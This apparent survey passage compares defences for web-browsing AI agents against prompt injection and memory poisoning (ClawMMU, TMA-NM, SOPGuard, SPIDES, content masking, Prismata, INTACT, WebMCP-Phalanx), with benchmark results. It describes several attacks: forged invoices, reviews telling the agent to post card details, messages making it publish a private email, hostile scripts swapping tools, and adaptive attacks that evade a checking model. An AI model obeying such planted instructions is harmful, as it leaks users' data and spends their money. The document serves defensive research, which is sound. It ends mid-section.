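*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the hardware that checks a program's permissions whenever the program uses memory. Each piece of an agent's memory has a label listing its owner, the tasks that may use it, its origins and its authority. Software checks the label when content enters the context, is stored or retrieved, or supplies a detail for an action.

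When an agent reads a forged invoice containing a new bank account, ClawMMU marks the invoice as "Evidence", the lowest level, which the agent may read but not act on. A summary of the invoice keeps this level. If the agent tries to pay that account weeks later, ClawMMU traces the number to the invoice and blocks the payment unless the user approves it. ClawMMU also treats the model as an untrusted source, so an agent can't give its own notes more authority by rewriting them.

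The user can also revoke the invoice after discovering the forgery. Each source has a counter that increases on revocation, and each memory derived from that source records the counter's value at the time the agent created the memory. If the two values no longer match, the software stops trusting the memory's label, even if the memory came from an old backup. This is useful because someone may discover a false source long after the agent has summarised it. But Hu and colleagues have only designed ClawMMU and have no test results yet.

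Xu and colleagues propose a firewall that compares a memory's authority with the risk of the action it supports. Outside content can justify reading something, but a purchase, a message or a password change requires the user's recorded confirmation for that target. When the records were accurate, the firewall blocked every unauthorised high-risk action they tested. In a test based on 3,680 web pages, two text filters let through 61 and 69 percent of attacks.

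The firewall's perfect result follows largely from the set-up, since the attacks were unconfirmed actions, which the firewall blocks. The tests in which Xu and colleagues damaged the records are more informative, because they show how much the firewall depends on the records it receives. When 20 percent of the source records were missing, no attack succeeded, but almost 19 percent of legitimate actions failed. When they forged 10 percent of the confirmations, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

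In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) identifies three ways a claim from an untrusted source can come to look trustworthy. The agent can rewrite it as a note, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. Louck's system, TMA-NM, records the source of information when it arrives and gives anything derived from untrusted information the same low authority. An action that relies on untrusted memory needs either support from two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, or the user's approval of that exact action.

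Louck compared TMA-NM with other types of defence on eight models. The table shows the share of attacks that led to a harmful action.

| Defence | Direct attacks | Attacks that disguise the source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking which items each memory came from | 0% | 47% |
| Controlling data flow within one session only | 84% | 68% |
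| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Scoring the text failed because a disguised claim looks like any other note. Tracking how memories were derived failed mainly when the agent's rewriting broke the recorded link or a trusted tool repeated the claim. In a test with Mem0, a widely used memory program that rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50 percent of sessions without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. The agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions both with and without TMA-NM.

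A computer check of Louck's design found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states of a small model. The guarantee depends on labels being correct on arrival, and the pre-filled requests that Microsoft found show how that assumption could fail. Fei and colleagues argue that recording the source isn't enough when an attacker can write to a saved session. The attacker could replay an old message that the user really wrote, or delete a later one that cancelled it, so their own check covers the order and completeness of messages.

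None of these designs would do much about a biased recommendation. TMA-NM controls actions such as payments, and Louck reports that poisoned memories still often influenced the agent's answers. A company that got an assistant to remember it as the best supplier could therefore still benefit if the user, rather than the agent, made the purchase.

Louck's and Xu's systems don't really divide memory by web origin either. They distinguish the user, trusted tools and outside content, and nearly every website falls into the last group. This is enough to prevent a web page from authorising a payment, but not to decide whether the bank's website or a phishing site is the better source for the bank's telephone number. To decide that, the agent needs a memory that keeps the actual web origin and a rule for which origins are authoritative on which subjects.

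### Keeping secrets apart

Broad categories are even less useful for protecting secrets. The delivery address would count as outside content because it came from the shop's website, and that label wouldn't stop the agent from typing it into another site. Hu and colleagues state that ClawMMU doesn't guarantee the confidentiality of anything the agent can read. However, ClawMMU builds each context for one owner and one set of tasks, which keeps private notes out of unrelated work.

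A closer equivalent of partitioned browser storage would file each memory under the site where the agent learned it and retrieve it only when the agent was working on that site. This is feasible for long-term memory because ordinary software can select the entries before the model sees them, but it isn't feasible for a context. It would also prevent some leaks that labels on text miss, since a fact that never enters the context can't influence what the agent clicks.

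No one appears to have published a test of memory divided by origin in a browsing agent. Users would lose much of the convenience of memory. An agent that learned on a shopping site that the user buys gluten-free flour couldn't use that fact on a recipe site. The user could copy the fact into a profile shared by every task, but then the agent's choices could reveal it to any site.

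## Which attacks stay inside one origin?

Neither origin sets nor origin labels can distinguish between two pieces of text from the same origin. This is a serious gap because an attacker who can post on a site where the user has an account may be able to steal data or trigger actions without the agent leaving that site.

### One origin, many authors

A product page at an online shop might contain the shop's price and "buy" button, a stranger's review, and the last digits of the user's saved card, all from `https://shop.example`. Zverev and colleagues use a page like this to show that an origin label doesn't record who wrote each part or who should see it. The shop wrote the price, anyone could have written the review, and only the user and the shop should see the card digits. If the agent trusts everything from the shop's origin, the review can trigger a purchase, but if it trusts nothing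 from there, the user has to approve every purchase, including the ones they asked for.

A shop can make reviews harmless to an ordinary browser by stripping out code, because the browser doesn't follow instructions written in plain text. An agent may still follow them. *Prismata*, by Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026), calls this kind of attack "cross-site prompting", after cross-site scripting. In its main example, a review contains an instruction to reply to it with the user's card details. The review, the reply form and the card details are all within the shop's origin, so the agent never sends anything to another origin. The attacker collects the details by visiting the shop and reading the reply.

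Other companies also add content to a site's pages. An advert in an iframe keeps its own origin, but many advertisers and analytics firms instead supply a script that runs as part of the page, and anything the script adds has the page's origin. Iqbal measured how common this is on the home pages of 1,270 popular websites in September 2026 by recording which script created or changed each element (a heading, link, button or other building block of a page). A browser going by origin alone would attribute 10 percent of the elements on an average page to third parties, while the figure based on the recordings was 22.7 percent. Overall, the browser's method missed 58.7 percent of third-party elements, including 90 percent of those that accept typed text.

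Browser makers have mostly failed to isolate parts of an origin from each other, because scripts in one part can access the others. Isolation is easier in one respect for developers of the software that controls an agent, because they can limit what the model sees and does without changing how the page's scripts interact.

### A private address in a public profile

Zverev and colleagues tested the social network attack that no origin set would prevent. In this attack, a direct message tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard never triggered an approval request, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

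SOPGuard worked as intended, since the address and the profile had the same origin and there was no mismatch to report. Because it checks for mismatches, it also had a violation rate of 0.00 on SOPBench, where every attack tries to move data from a private page at one origin to a public page at another, so any successful attack would be a mismatch by definition. Wang and colleagues chose this scope because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on attacks within a single origin and largely ignored flows between origins. Their result is good evidence that SOPGuard enforces its rule, but it can't show whether that rule is enough to contain prompt injection.

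An injection that makes the agent press "buy" or delete a project may also get past SOPGuard, which checks only text.

### How SPIDES decides what an agent may do

SPIDES labels individual elements instead of whole origins. As in its treatment of stored data, one label gives an element's integrity and the other lists who may read it. The labels work as follows:

1. The user keeps a list of origins whose operators they trust, which could start from a public reputation database. SPIDES treats everything from any other origin as untrusted and public.
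2. The operator of a trusted origin adds labels to the page's HTML. An element without a label takes the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it. If there is none, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public.
3. The software around the model keeps a label for the agent's whole context, which starts as trusted and public.
4. Before the model sees a page, the software replaces some elements with numbered variables. It hides any element that would make the context's label stricter.
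5. If the agent asks to see a hidden element, the context takes on the stricter label for the rest of the task.

If *I* is an element's integrity and *R* is its set of permitted readers, the rule in step 4 hides the element exactly when

(*I*<sub>ctx</sub> = trusted and *I* = untrusted) or *R*<sub>ctx</sub> ⊈ *R*,

where *I*<sub>ctx</sub> and *R*<sub>ctx</sub> are the labels of the context. On the shop's page, the agent at first sees the price and two variables, one for the review and one for the card. If it asks to see the card, the permitted readers of the context shrink to the user and the shop. The review stays hidden.

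SPIDES then applies two policies to the agent's actions. The "trusted action" policy requires that nothing untrusted is in the context or in the action's inputs. The "permitted flow" policy requires that the destination is allowed to read the data. If *R*<sub>arg</sub> is the set of permitted readers of the variables in the action, the destination *o* must satisfy

*o* ∈ *R*<sub>arg</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>ctx</sub>.

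Different actions have to meet different requirements.

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading a page or switching tabs | None |
| Typing or choosing an option without submitting | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Clicking, submitting or navigating, on a trusted origin | Trusted action |
| Clicking, submitting or navigating, on an untrusted origin | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Running the agent's own code in a page | Always blocked |

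When an action other than running code fails its requirement, SPIDES prompts the user. The rule for clicks is stricter on trusted origins because Zverev and colleagues assume that the user has accounts only there. Under that assumption, a click on an unknown website can send data out but can't spend the user's money through an account on that site.

In the social network attack, the direct message is untrusted, so reading it makes the agent's context untrusted. The agent may still type the recovery address into the profile form, because the social network is already allowed to read that address. But saving the profile takes a click on a trusted origin, which an agent with an untrusted context can't make without approval. SPIDES prevented the leak in all 25 runs.

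The reader label alone would not have stopped this attack. It can list only the user and web origins as readers, so it can't allow the social network to read the address while excluding the network's other members. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that SPIDES could miss some leaks within an origin for this reason. The integrity label stopped this attack, but only because the site required a click to save. SPIDES assumes that filling in a field has no lasting effect until the user submits it, but some websites save text as the user types.

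SPIDES also does little to prevent leaks caused by an agent's own mistakes. It lets the agent send private data anywhere if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. The leaks in *AgentTell* involved no injection, so SPIDES would probably let an agent register through the user's trade union on a trusted event site.

### MicroNet

To compare defences, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. Sixteen of the sites are on the user's trusted list, and the researchers labelled the elements on those sites by hand or with software they checked. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks.

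Of the 56 attacks, 26 stay within one origin and 30 cross between origins. Half try to leak data and half try to make the agent act under the user's account. The attacker posts on an honest site in 29 attacks, controls an iframe in 16 and runs a whole website in 11. The attacker's text contains an instruction to the agent in 50 attacks and false data that the agent needs for its task in the other six.

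The tests assume that the model never rejects an injected instruction. When one reaches the main model, the test software replaces the model's response with a fixed series of actions that carries out the attack. The defence can then block those actions or ask the user, who always recognises an attack and refuses. For the six attacks with false data, the researchers couldn't predict how the model would use the data, so they let it respond normally. The table combines the published success rates for the two types of attack into one overall rate. Content masking is an earlier defence that hides untrusted text from the agent.

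| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | Content masking | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 57.9% | 6.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 58.2% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 53.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 65.7% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 73.2% | 6.1% | 0% |

The two Opus models have lower rates without a defence, which is odd because the test replaces the model's response. In the ordinary tasks, the provider's safety filters blocked some of these models' responses to pages or documents containing credentials and phishing messages. Similar blocking may have ended some attack runs early.

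Some of the attacks that succeeded against SOPGuard must have crossed origins. Same-origin attacks make up 46 percent of the total, but at least 53 percent of all attacks succeeded with every model. Even if every same-origin attack succeeded, about four cross-origin attacks must also have succeeded with Opus 5.5, and about 15 with Sonnet 5. In these attacks, text at one origin probably led the agent to press a button at another. The agent can do this without writing any data from the first origin, so SOPGuard has nothing to compare.

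Zverev and colleagues claim that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is neither sufficient nor necessary. These results strongly support the claim that it isn't sufficient, since one reliable same-origin leak would have been enough to prove that, and the tests found many. But the rates are a poor guide to how often SOPGuard would fail in practice, because a current model would resist many of these injections.

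The zero for SPIDES is also less surprising than it looks, because the tests gave it correct labels and a perfect user, and its policies forbid exactly the kinds of action that the attacks needed. The same team designed the defence, the attacks and the labels. The result still shows that the policies cover a wide range of attacks and that the code enforces them. On a real website, SPIDES's protection would depend heavily on whether anyone supplies correct labels.

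### Masking what strangers wrote

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents content masking, a simpler design by an overlapping team. The site's operator marks the parts of each page it can't vouch for, such as reviews and listings from outside sellers, and the agent sees a numbered placeholder instead of that text. The agent can still see the layout, so it can sort products or open the account page without reading the masked text.

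When the agent needs something from a hidden part, it asks a second model, which can read the text but can't act. The answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list of at most ten options. An injection may fool the second model, but it can't pass a sentence back through a yes-or-no answer. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element, which keeps the answers from gradually spelling out the text. If a task requires free text, such as a contributor's name, the user has to approve it before the agent sees it.

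Nikolić and colleagues tested the design with Claude Sonnet 4 on GitLab, using strengthened versions of the WASP attacks. Attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time without a defence, 8 percent with a written warning to the agent, and never with masking.

A false answer can do damage even though it can't contain an instruction. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project, and the project names are hidden. The agent asks whether each name is the right one. If an attacker's project gets a false "yes", the agent shares the wrong project. In MicroNet, attacks with false data succeeded against masking 43 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the model. The overall success rates against masking were 4.6 to 6.8 percent, mainly because only six of the 56 attacks used false data. If half the attacks had used it, the overall rates would have been about 22 to 32 percent.

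SPIDES avoids this by also hiding the second model's answers, or by marking the context as untrusted if the agent reads them. Masking also has no labels for private data, so while it stops a review from instructing the agent to leak the user's card number, it doesn't prevent an agent that is misled in some other way from posting the number.

Both designs assume an honest operator whose site has no cross-site scripting flaws, since a hostile script could alter the labels. Nikolić and colleagues think labelling is a modest request. They needed 15 to 30 rules per site to cover GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, and cite an estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic. Labelling a few thousand sites could therefore protect a large share of browsing, although half the traffic would remain unprotected.

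However, a single labeling mistake can break the guarantee. When the researchers wrongly marked the element containing the attacks as trusted, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 6 percent. With margins of error of 5 to 8 points, this is indistinguishable from the 8 percent rate with a written warning.

Default labels could make such errors common. In SPIDES, an unlabelled element on a trusted site counts as trusted unless it is inside a labelled one. An advertiser's script can add elements that the operator never saw, and Iqbal argues that no operator could label all such content in advance. Operators could reduce the problem by labelling the whole area where they expect a script to write, but this wouldn't cover scripts that write elsewhere.

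### Inferring labels from a page's structure

Many operators will never label their pages, so some designs try to infer the labels automatically. This is difficult because a model that reads a review to judge its trustworthiness is exposed to any prompt injection in the review.

Nikolić and colleagues removed all text from the page before asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the untrusted parts. The model saw only the arrangement of elements and the names developers had given them, such as "post-content". Its F1 score was 0.997 on Reddit, 0.879 on Booking.com and 0.840 on GitLab. On GitLab, the published figures imply that the model missed about a tenth of the kinds of element it should have hidden, which is worrying because a single mistake can weaken the defence.

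Prismata leaves the text in place but gives the labelling model very little of it at a time. A web page is a tree of nested boxes that contain its buttons, links and fields. For each of these elements, the model receives the user's task and the chain of boxes leading to the element, and labels whether the task needs it. A review at the bottom of the page isn't on the chain leading to the account settings, so it can't influence the decision about them.

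A second check covers attacker text that does lie on the chain. It works from the outside in, labelling each layer before it sees the next one. If it meets a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything inside as written by users and reads no further. The element gets the stricter of the two results:

cap(*e*) = min(cap<sub>gate</sub>(*e*), cap<sub>parser</sub>(*e*)).

Here cap(*e*) is what the agent may do with element *e*, ranging from nothing to reading it to full use. Another model, given only the user's request, selects which kinds of author the task requires. Prismata removes content by all other kinds of author from the agent's view.

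An attacker can influence both checks only by placing text on the chain to a useful element, with no warning sign before that text. Villa and colleagues looked for such places in 5,664 saved pages, using two language models to classify the content. Of 90,408 places with untrusted content, 1,086 contained something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no earlier warning sign. All but 15 of the 94 were ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site.

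These figures are encouraging, but they don't mean an attack has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through, because attackers choose where to post and would look for one of the rare places. The number of sites with at least one such place would be more informative.

In the main tests, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. When there was no attack, it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 29.9 to 26.6 percent. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini and was not very capable to begin with, so this drop is about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise do.

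Those tests provide less evidence about attacks within one origin than it may seem from the headline number, because all three attacks were pop-ups that tried to get the agent to click through to a hostile website. Villa and colleagues also tried an attack that used the site's own account page to change the user's email address. It succeeded in one of 21 attempts without Prismata and in none of 21 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

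On 20 sample pages, the labels from Prismata's most cautious labelling model matched a human expert's for 98.7 percent of the elements it let through. An agent that saw 100 such elements would therefore typically see about one that the expert would have restricted.

Prismata assumes a benign site that follows normal security practice, and it handles only text, not images. It also does not stop attacks that fit the user's task. For example, if the user wants the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to read the reviews, and a fake one can influence its choice.

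### Deciding one element at a time

Iqbal argues that labels from an operator or a model will always miss some text, which then reaches a model that can see the whole page. INTACT, the design in Iqbal's October 2026 paper, instead limits what any text can affect, whether or not it is labeled correctly.

The model processes one element at a time. Its input is the user's request, the element's text and a log of the actions chosen so far, but not the text of any other element. It then chooses whether to click the element, type in it, select an option or do nothing. Ordinary code applies that choice to the element, so the model can't select a different one. The code also rejects any action the element doesn't support. For example, a paragraph can't be clicked, so injected text in a paragraph has no effect even if the model follows it. If a third party created or changed the element, the user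 must approve the action.

To test this, Iqbal added attacks to copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model, GPT-6 Luna, to follow any instructions it found. A conventional agent that read the whole page at once followed the attack on 73.1 percent of the pages. With INTACT, the attack reached the plan on 12.8 percent of the pages, where it could at most produce a request for the user's approval.

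The results differed greatly by type of attack. Half of the attacks tried to make the agent click something that belonged to someone else, and almost none of these got past the planner. The other half asked the agent to type data from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's own form. When the form was in the page itself and not in a frame, INTACT planned to act on it more than 40 percent of the time, usually by clicking a "continue" button that looked like a normal next step. But INTACT never copied the data, whereas the conventional agent did so in 345 of 546 cases. INTACT's model had not seen the data when it decided what to do with the form, although in one case it guessed a single word correctly.

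INTACT is weaker against malicious reviews than this suggests. It assumes the site is honest and trusts whatever the site's own server delivers. A shop usually stores its customers' reviews on that server, so INTACT would treat them as the shop's content and wouldn't ask for approval before the agent clicked a link inside one. The element-by-element method still protects the user to some extent, since the review can't influence what the agent does with the reply form or the "buy" button.

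The method also has drawbacks. The model can't compare two prices if it never sees them together. Planning took a median of 83 seconds per task instead of 2.5, although Iqbal estimates that making the calls in parallel would cut this to about 12. An AI judge found that INTACT could no longer do 3.7 percent of the tasks, but the test covered plans for a single page, and the plans were never carried out.

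### Scripts that share an origin

Like reviews and adverts, the scripts on a page can have different owners. This matters more under WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools to an agent. For example, a shop could register a "check out" tool, which the agent would call instead of finding and pressing the right buttons.

*WebMCP-Phalanx*, by Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), points out that a shop's own code, an advertiser's script and an analytics script all run under the shop's origin and register their tools in one shared list. In the draft the researchers tested, the list didn't record which script had registered each tool. A hostile advertising script could remove the shop's checkout tool or replace it with its own, and the agent could not detect the change.

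The proposed fix gives each script a secret credential when it registers a tool. Only a script that presents the credential can change or remove that tool. The fix reduced successful attacks of this kind from 20 out of 20 attempts to none.

The credential proves that the same script is in control, but not that the script is trustworthy. A hostile script gets a valid credential for its own tools just as the shop does. Lee and colleagues hid instructions in a tool's description or in the results it returned, and showed that an origin label does little to stop such attacks. The table shows how many of 80 attacks succeeded with each level of defence.

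| Defence | Instructions in the description | Instructions in the results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Trust labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Labels, with text removed by fixed rules | 25 | 2 |
| Labels, with a second model checking the text | 0 | 2 |

Labels alone made essentially no difference, because every tool came from the shop's origin and looked equally legitimate. The second model did much better, but it is a detector and can be evaded. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew the second model's instructions and could revise each attempt, 15 of 16 attacks succeeded. The attacker put its message in the tool's name, and the agent called the tool before the check was finished, so the attacker didn't need to fool the second model about the description. Lee and colleagues recommend holding every call until the check is complete, but haven't tested this.

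Removing a hostile tool leaves its earlier output in the agent's context. In another test, a tool on one page returned instructions about a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a different page. Attacks succeeded 80 percent of the time without a defence and 70 percent of the time when the browser deleted the tool during the move. They stopped only when the software also treated the tool's earlier output as untrusted.

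The attacker in these tests is unusually powerful, because a hostile script running under the shop's origin can already read the page and press its buttons without an agent. Iqbal excludes such attackers for this reason. An agent would still give the script new capabilities, because it may be carrying data from other origins and may have permission to act on those origins.

To separate scripts within an origin, the browser would have to identify which script is responsible for each tool or element. Lee and colleagues argue that code running in the page can't do this reliably, because another script in the same origin can falsify the evidence. Iqbal's recorder has this weakness because it runs in the page, and Iqbal suggests building it into the browser. But even a browser that could identify an advertiser's script couldn't determine whether the shop wanted that script to offer a checkout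 tool. The shop would have to declare this, and Lee and colleagues want the WebMCP standard to include a way to do so.

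## What does isolation cost when a task spans several sites?

An origin boundary can block transfers that a task needs between websites, even if it is too loose within a single site. Parker writes that agents inherently have to work across websites, and gives an example much like the recipe and the shop. A defence that blocks such tasks makes the agent less useful, and one that asks the user about every transfer makes it slower and more tiresome to use.

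### Counting tasks that span sites

Nobody appears to have published data on how often people ask browsing agents to work on several sites in one task, but the cross-site tasks in benchmarks can be counted. *WebArena* (2023), an early benchmark with simulated websites such as a shop and a forum, has 812 tasks. *SkillAny* (2026), a study of how agents learn skills, removes every cross-site task and uses the remaining 764, which implies that 48 were cross-site. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of tedious chores on similar websites, has 65 cross-site tasks out of 532.

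Newer benchmarks have larger shares of multi-site tasks. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) presents 300 tasks for 20 web applications modelled on services such as Slack and Notion. *WebAnything* (2026) reports on 6,172 automatically labelled tasks for training agents. The benchmarks in *CAP* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) and *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026) consist only of multi-site tasks.

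| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks that span sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 48 | 6% |
| WebChoreArena | 532 | 65 | 12% |
| WebArena-Pro | 300 | 96 | 32% |
| WebAnything | 6,172 | 2,326 | 38% |
| MicroNet | 56 | 22 | 39% |
| CAP | 420 | 420 | 100% |
| Odysseys | 200 | 200 | 100% |

These shares depend on what the researchers wanted to test, so they don't measure how often users need tasks that span several sites. WebArena's annotators had instructions to make their tasks unusual, for instance by asking for a Reddit account identical to the user's GitLab one. Jang and colleagues rejected any generated task that used fewer than two sites. The benchmarks also define these tasks differently. MicroNet, the set of linked websites that Zverev and colleagues built, counts a task as cross-origin only if information has to pass between origins, while WebArena-Pro counts tasks that involve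 two or more applications. A task on a single website can also involve several origins, for example if the user logs in through a separate identity provider.

The Odysseys benchmark comes closest to data on real use. Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the United States and Britain, who labelled 2,380 "journeys" in their own Chrome histories. The researchers kept 696. Most were short, so the researchers used a language model to chain related ones into 90 of the benchmark's 200 tasks. They wrote another 30 themselves and generated the remaining 80 with a model. The histories show what people look up by hand, but the researchers largely determined how sites are combined.

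Odysseys also leaves out journeys that needed a login, and CAP leaves out websites that require one. These exclusions make the tests easier to run but remove the tasks in which a hijacked agent could do the most harm. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, notes that evidence on which environments agents access is still limited.

Tasks that span sites are harder even without isolation. In WebArena-Pro, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol completed 67.2 percent of single-site tasks and 52.1 percent of cross-site ones. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 completed 65.7 and 55.2 percent. To measure how much a defence reduces task completion, researchers therefore have to run the same tasks with and without it.

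### What passes between the sites

Some tasks involve several sites but don't require moving information between them. One request in Odysseys asks for a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts, a check on whether Le Creuset sells a certain pot in light green, and a video about installing a dishwasher part. An agent could do each job in a separate context and give the user three answers, so even strict isolation should interfere little with the task.

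Other tasks copy data from one site to another. In one WebArena-Pro task, the agent must create a Notion page that summarises a support ticket and names the person assigned to it. The request already specifies the source and destination of the information. The agent can move the text without reading it by passing a placeholder to a second model that writes the summary.

In the hardest tasks, what the agent reads on one site determines what it should do on another. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. The agent can't know which ten actions to take until it has read the email.

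Zverev and colleagues call the copying tasks data-independent and the to-do list kind data-dependent. Let *q* be the user's request, *u* the untrusted or private data, and *a*(*q*, *u*) the series of actions that completes the task, with any copied text represented by a placeholder. A task is data-independent if

*a*(*q*, *u*) = *a*(*q*, *u′*)

for all possible *u* and *u′*. The text in the placeholder changes, but the actions don't. In a data-dependent task, different text should lead to different actions, and this is also how an injection works. If the software hides the email, the agent can't do the task. If it reveals the email, the software can't tell whether the seventh item on the list came from the user's colleague or from an attacker. Comparing origins doesn't settle the matter, because both would have the email provider's origin.

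Of MicroNet's 22 cross-origin tasks, 15 are data-independent and seven are data-dependent. Eight of the 34 single-origin tasks are also data-dependent. Dependence on untrusted text is therefore a separate problem from crossing between sites, although seven tasks have both.

### Ways to authorise a transfer

One option is to treat the user's original request as permission. Chrome's gate does this when it judges which origins are relevant to a task. SPIDES does it by letting the agent send private data to any origin as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. This approach doesn't require further questions to the user, but the model has to interpret the request correctly, and the permission no longer covers everything once the agent has read a stranger's text. Parker says users must still confirm some steps in Chrome that the request may already imply, such as signing in with a saved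 password, paying or sending a message.

SOPGuard instead requires the user's approval each time data would move from one origin to another. Wang and colleagues chose this over blocking because many transfers are intentional. Their example is a user who wants the agent to send a shipping address from a shopping site to a trusted contact on Discord.

A third approach fixes the plan before the agent reads any page. Kolluri and colleagues describe CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind in which the plan can't depend on anything the agent's tools return. For the recipe, the plan might be to extract the ingredients and add each one to the basket. A hostile comment couldn't add a step that opens the user's email, though it might still corrupt the list of ingredients. The approach suits copying but doesn't work for the to-do list, because nobody can write the ten steps in advance. Planning is also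 harder on the web than with purpose-built tools, because the agent has to anticipate pages it hasn't seen.

Finally, the site that holds the data can name the permitted recipients. With SPIDES's reader labels, a shop might list its delivery company as a permitted reader of the customer's address. The agent may then type the address into the delivery company's form even after reading untrusted text, although submitting the form on a trusted site would still need approval. Public information such as a price needs no list. Listing recipients works for regular business partners, but a shop can't know which note-taking app each customer uses. As with CORS, the site's operator decides instead of the user. Zverev and colleagues also warn of false alarms when origins represent the same reader differently.

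### Thirty-three approvals for a product name

Zverev and colleagues use one MicroNet task to show the drawbacks that requiring approval at each crossing between sites can have. A deals website advertises a discount on a speaker, and the user asks the agent to check it against the regular price on a shopping search engine. The agent has to carry the product's name from one site to the other, but the name is public and searching for it harms nobody.

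SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, for a total of 33 requests. SPIDES requested approval in four of the 25, for a total of nine. None of those nine requests occurred merely because the name had crossed origins. They followed an invalid target, an attempt to run code in the browser, or the agent's decision to reveal hidden text.

The speaker task is unusually bad for SOPGuard, which averaged 1.32 approvals on it, six times its average of 0.22 over all the tasks that agents completed. SPIDES averaged 1.84 over those tasks.

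SOPGuard's lower average number of approvals doesn't make it safer, since an agent with no defence would average zero. Many of SPIDES's extra approval requests come from guarding clicks that SOPGuard doesn't check, and those clicks are largely why more than half of MicroNet's attacks got past SOPGuard.

The average of 0.22 also suggests that SOPGuard doesn't ask about every crossing. Since 39 percent of the tasks need at least one crossing, asking once in each of those would average about 0.39, assuming agents completed tasks with and without crossings equally often. SOPGuard probably missed some transfers, or the agent made them by following links instead of typing.

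### How many tasks the agent still completes

To test completion, Zverev and colleagues ran MicroNet's 56 ordinary tasks without attacks and approved every request. The table combines the published rates for data-independent and data-dependent tasks.

| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | Content masking | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 67.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 77.2% |
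| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 48.9% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 58.2% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 56.1% | 82.2% |

SPIDES reduced performance by 5 to 11 percentage points with the two GPT models and Sonnet 5. With Opus 5.5, performance was better with SPIDES than with no defence, because hiding documents with credentials kept them from triggering Anthropic's safety filters. That advantage could disappear if Anthropic adjusted the filters, so the results for the other three models are a better guide to how SPIDES affects performance.

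SPIDES also uses more computing. The researchers estimate that a task cost $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, depending on the model, and $0.17 to $0.66 with no defence. These estimates ignore discounts for text that the provider has already processed.

Oddly, SPIDES completed 92 to 99 percent of the data-dependent tasks but only 58 to 82 percent of the data-independent ones. This doesn't show that data-dependent tasks are easy to secure, because the two groups contain different tasks and all the data-dependent ones used a "negative" version of the page. "Negative" presumably means that the condition the agent had to check wasn't met. If so, the right response was often to do nothing, and the test barely measured whether the agent could act on what it had read.

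Comparing defences on the same data-dependent tasks is more informative. Zverev and colleagues extended content masking so that the second model could store free text, but the main agent still couldn't read it. With the GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude models, this version completed 69 to 81 percent of the data-dependent tasks, roughly 15 to 25 percentage points fewer than SPIDES. The main difference is that SPIDES lets the agent look at hidden text when it has to, but then requires more approvals. Agents did this 1.1 to 2.7 times per task on average.

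### Why SOPGuard's own tests found no loss

Wang and colleagues tested a browser with and without SOPGuard on four sets of ordinary tasks and found no significant difference in scores. With GPT-5.4, adding SOPGuard changed the score from 0.328 to 0.324 on Mind2Web, from 0.220 to 0.212 on WebArena-Infinity Hard and from 0.156 to 0.167 on REAL. The score stayed at 1.000 on 100 cases from SOPBench. Five runs are too few to rule out a small loss, but no average changed by more than 0.012 with any of the three models.

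The choice of tasks explains part of this. The first three sets test general browsing ability, and CAP cites Mind2Web as an example of a benchmark that focuses on single sites. SOPGuard doesn't need to ask anything when the agent writes text into the site the text came from. The 100 SOPBench cases do use pages from different origins, but they normally give the agent one task on the first page and an unrelated task on the second. They are therefore probably like the request for a recipe, a pot and a video, in which no information has to move between sites.

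Zverev and colleagues point out that if a benchmark has no ordinary tasks that need cross-origin transfers, even a defence that blocked every transfer would seem not to limit what the agent can do. They also compare five benchmarks and find that WASP and SOPBench have no data-dependent tasks, and that WARP and DoomArena have none that involve confidential data.

The scoring explains the rest, because once the user approves a transfer, the agent finishes the task and gets full marks, however many questions it asked. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of approvals in these tests. The MicroNet results support their finding only for task completion, where SOPGuard came within 3 points of the undefended agent with every model even though 22 of the tasks need a transfer. SOPGuard's main drawback is therefore the user time and attention it takes, which a completion rate doesn't measure.

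### Limiting the number of approvals

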